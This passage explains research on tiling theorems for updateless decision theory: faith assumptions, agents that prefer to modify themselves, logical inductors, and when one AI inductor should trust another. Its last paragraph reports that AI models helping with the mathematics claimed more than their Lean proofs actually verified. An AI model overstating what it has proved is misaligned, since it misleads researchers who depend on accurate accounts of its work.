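6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will respond to o′ with R. Conditioning on this adds nothing, so the value equals the highest value of E(u | o: a) for any *a*.

So *fix* is worth no more than the best ordinary action, and the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. This holds even if the agent does not know what it will do when it observes o′, so the result satisfies the literal form of the Vingean principle.

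The agent with the two buttons shows why the theorem needs Action Coordination. If g is 0.2, red is the best second press on its own, but the best pair of presses includes green. If the agent could press green the first time and also force itself to press green the second time, it would modify itself in this way, because doing so would be worth $10, while an ordinary press of either button is worth at most $4.

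An appendix to *Understanding Trust* gives a version of the theorem with a simpler form of the faith assumption, but this version requires the agent to be certain that learning one of its responses would never change which response to another observation is best. This condition excludes many ordinary problems in which two choices have to be coordinated.

### Whether the agent can value a choice it has not made

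Faith in Joint Argmax may look harmless, since the best option is by definition at least as good as any other. But the assumption is about what the agent expects when it conditions on a description of its later action instead of on the action itself. Suppose an agent can sell or hold at noon, and that in the morning it can either wait or force itself to sell at noon. Pretending to modify itself has no effect of its own. The agent's estimates are:

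- Selling at noon is worth 6.
- Holding at noon is worth 4.
- "Whatever I choose at noon" is worth 5.

The last estimate would make sense if the agent thought its rule was equally likely to choose either action. It has an estimate for each action, but it hasn't worked out the result of comparing them.

The agent modifies itself because forcing itself to sell is worth 6 by Fine-Grained Fairness, while waiting is worth only 5. The first three steps of the proof are correct, but the fourth fails because it requires 6 to be at most 5. The agent might well have sold at noon anyway, and then the modification would gain nothing. An agent like this would rather fix any later action it can already evaluate than leave the choice to its own rule, and it could gradually replace the rule with a list of fixed answers.

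To satisfy the assumption, the agent has to value "whatever I choose at noon" at 6 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't have to know its later action but has to value it as accurately as if it did. The assumption also allows overestimates. An agent that valued its noon choice at 7 would never modify itself either, even though neither action is worth more than 6. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with enough confidence in its rule will keep it, but not that the confidence is justified.

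The proof also uses nested expectations, because the agent has to reason about the calculation it will use to choose. These expectations require self-describing probabilities like Christiano's, which no program can compute.

The limit on self-modification is severe too. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax it, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences. Demski and colleagues present all their results as mathematical sketches.

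### A prior from before the agent has thought

Demski and colleagues would like to remove the strongest assumptions by basing UDT on a logical inductor, which can represent uncertainty about the results of its own calculations. But UDT acts on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Following commitments that would have looked best under such a prior could be disastrous.

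A good version of UDT would therefore need to use what it learns by thinking, much as it can already use ordinary evidence. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Omega tosses the coin several times while you watch, so that you can estimate the bias, and then makes the toss that counts. If that toss lands tails, Omega must work out whether you would have paid after heads, which it can do in two ways.

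In the first version, Omega considers what you would have done after the tosses you actually saw. Let h be your estimate of the chance of heads. A policy of paying after those tosses gains $100 with probability 1 − h and loses $10 with probability h, so it is worthwhile if

100(1 − h) > 10h, which means h < 10/11.

With a uniform prior over the bias, nine heads in nine tosses bring h to exactly 10/11, and you are indifferent. After a tenth head, h is 11/12, and refusing is the better choice.

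In the second version, Omega considers what you would have done after every series of tosses you might have seen, and pays you with a probability equal to the total probability that you would have paid. The tosses you saw no longer affect whether you should pay. A policy of paying after a given series adds that series's prior probability to the chance that Omega rewards you if the last toss lands tails. Tails has a prior probability of 1/2, so the policy gains $50 for each unit of probability added. It costs at most $10 per unit, even if the coin is almost certain to land heads. An agent following UDT therefore pays after ten heads as well.

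Although the prior and the evidence are the same in both versions, UDT takes account of the evidence exactly when Omega does. More generally, UDT acts as though it had updated on an observation if its response affects neither how likely the different observations are nor how well things go after the others. A poor prior then does little harm, because the agent sets it aside unless it sees a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to be *computationally updateless*, which means treating the results of its own thinking in the same way and relying on its early prices only when it has a good reason.

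Deciding what counts as an observation is difficult when the agent is only thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's complete set of beliefs, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible state of belief. But on any given day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those prices is much longer than any of the priced sentences, so the inductor has no meaningful price for it.

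Eisenstat proposed an extension, Bayesian Logical Induction, which assigns prices to these long sentences as well. It treats tomorrow's price list as something the agent will observe. If Q is a possible price list for tomorrow, today's probability for φ given Q is the price of φ in Q. Today's price for φ must then be the average of its prices in all the possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is. Tomorrow's change in prices is an ordinary Bayesian update on the list the agent observes.

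These rules also permit an agent that is certain its prices will never change and so assigns probability zero to every change. Demski and colleagues regard the proposal as incomplete for this reason. They conjecture, but have not proved, that UDT 1.0 would work with such an inductor under additional conditions, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier developed a version of UDT for logical inductors, but by their own account it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

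### Learning to trust one's own choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated draft apparently from 2026, tries to weaken the faith assumption and replace it with learning. It shows no sign of outside review, so its theorems are best treated as claims. Its starting point is that the agent in the original proof must not know which action its rule will choose but must know what that action is worth.

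The draft first considers an agent whose faith falls short by an amount ε. Only step 4 uses Faith in Joint Argmax, and the values in steps 5 and 6 are equal, so the shortfall does not grow in the proof. The agent therefore prefers self-modification by at most ε. In the example of selling at noon, ε is 1, which is exactly how much more the agent expects from forcing itself to sell.

The draft then argues that ε shrinks if the agent faces the same decisions many times and is a boundedly rational inductive agent, as Oesterheld and colleagues define it. Suppose a hypothesis recommends waiting and then selling, and promises slightly less than 6. Following it earns at least that much on average, so, as with the $10 note, the agent's estimate has to rise from 5 to about 6. The draft treats errors in the last two assumptions similarly and claims that the average preference for self-modification tends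 to zero.

One condition on the problem remains, which is that the agent's action now must not be evidence about its later action. The draft gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that the agent can do X or Y now and C or D later:

| | later C | later D |
|---|---|---|
| X now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

X is better than Y whatever the agent does later. But if the agent believes that it will do D after X and C after Y, it values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8, so it chooses Y. The agent is treating its present action as evidence about its later one, which is a familiar problem in evidential decision theory.

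The draft gives two ways to do without this condition. The agent can consider only situations in which its chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives whatever it does later, which it can check with its own estimates. The best policy may then lie outside those situations. Or the agent can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, and so learn the value of each pair directly. It doesn't need to actually modify itself, because by Fine-Grained Fairness it can pretend to and then take the action that the modification would have forced.

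Even if the proofs are correct, an average that tends to zero allows the agent to prefer self-modification in some rounds. This is a weak guarantee when a single modification can be permanent. The commitment to explore also requires repeated decisions with stable average payoffs, and the draft acknowledges that an agent with only one decision can't use it. The result covers only modifications that force one response and leave the successor running on the same inductor. If the successor has its own inductor, there are two sets of prices, and the draft doesn't specify how the agent should compare them.

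### When one inductor should trust another

Demski had already moved away from the Löbian approach. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that probabilistic tiling results could be strong enough and that their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also preferred proving properties of a whole system to proving that every action is safe. In a September 2025 manuscript, he dropped the separate class of self-modifying actions and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

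Demski's research then turned from an agent that trusts itself to one that trusts a different agent. MATS, a mentoring programme for researchers in AI safety, has published two descriptions of his project. *Abram Demski*, apparently the earlier, starts with an agent trusting itself and ranks familiarity with UDT above familiarity with logical induction. In the other, MATS reports that he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory. He now models agents that update on what they learn, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another for the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

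The self-trust theorem doesn't establish that one inductor can trust another, because it is about later prices in the same market. A trader who notices that today's price is too low can buy now and sell later, but can't sell in another inductor's market. If the first inductor has access to the second's prices, its traders can presumably learn to rely on them for questions that eventually get settled. The problem remains for questions that nobody can settle before the agent has to decide whether to trust the answer.

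*what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 forum post apparently about the same project, reports its author's work with Anson Berns on this question. They take a criterion of trustworthiness from *Deference Done Better*, a work on when to defer to someone else's judgement, and translate it to logical inductors. Berns has focused on negative results, while the post's author has looked for designs that meet the criterion.

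Most of the mathematics came from conversations with AI models, which also wrote computer-checked proofs in Lean. When the post appeared, its author had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements, but had already found large gaps between what the AI models claimed and what Lean had verified. The author also warns that Lean can't distinguish a good model of the world from a bad one. Under this project's model, an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model omits updateless reasoning and self-fulfilling predictions.
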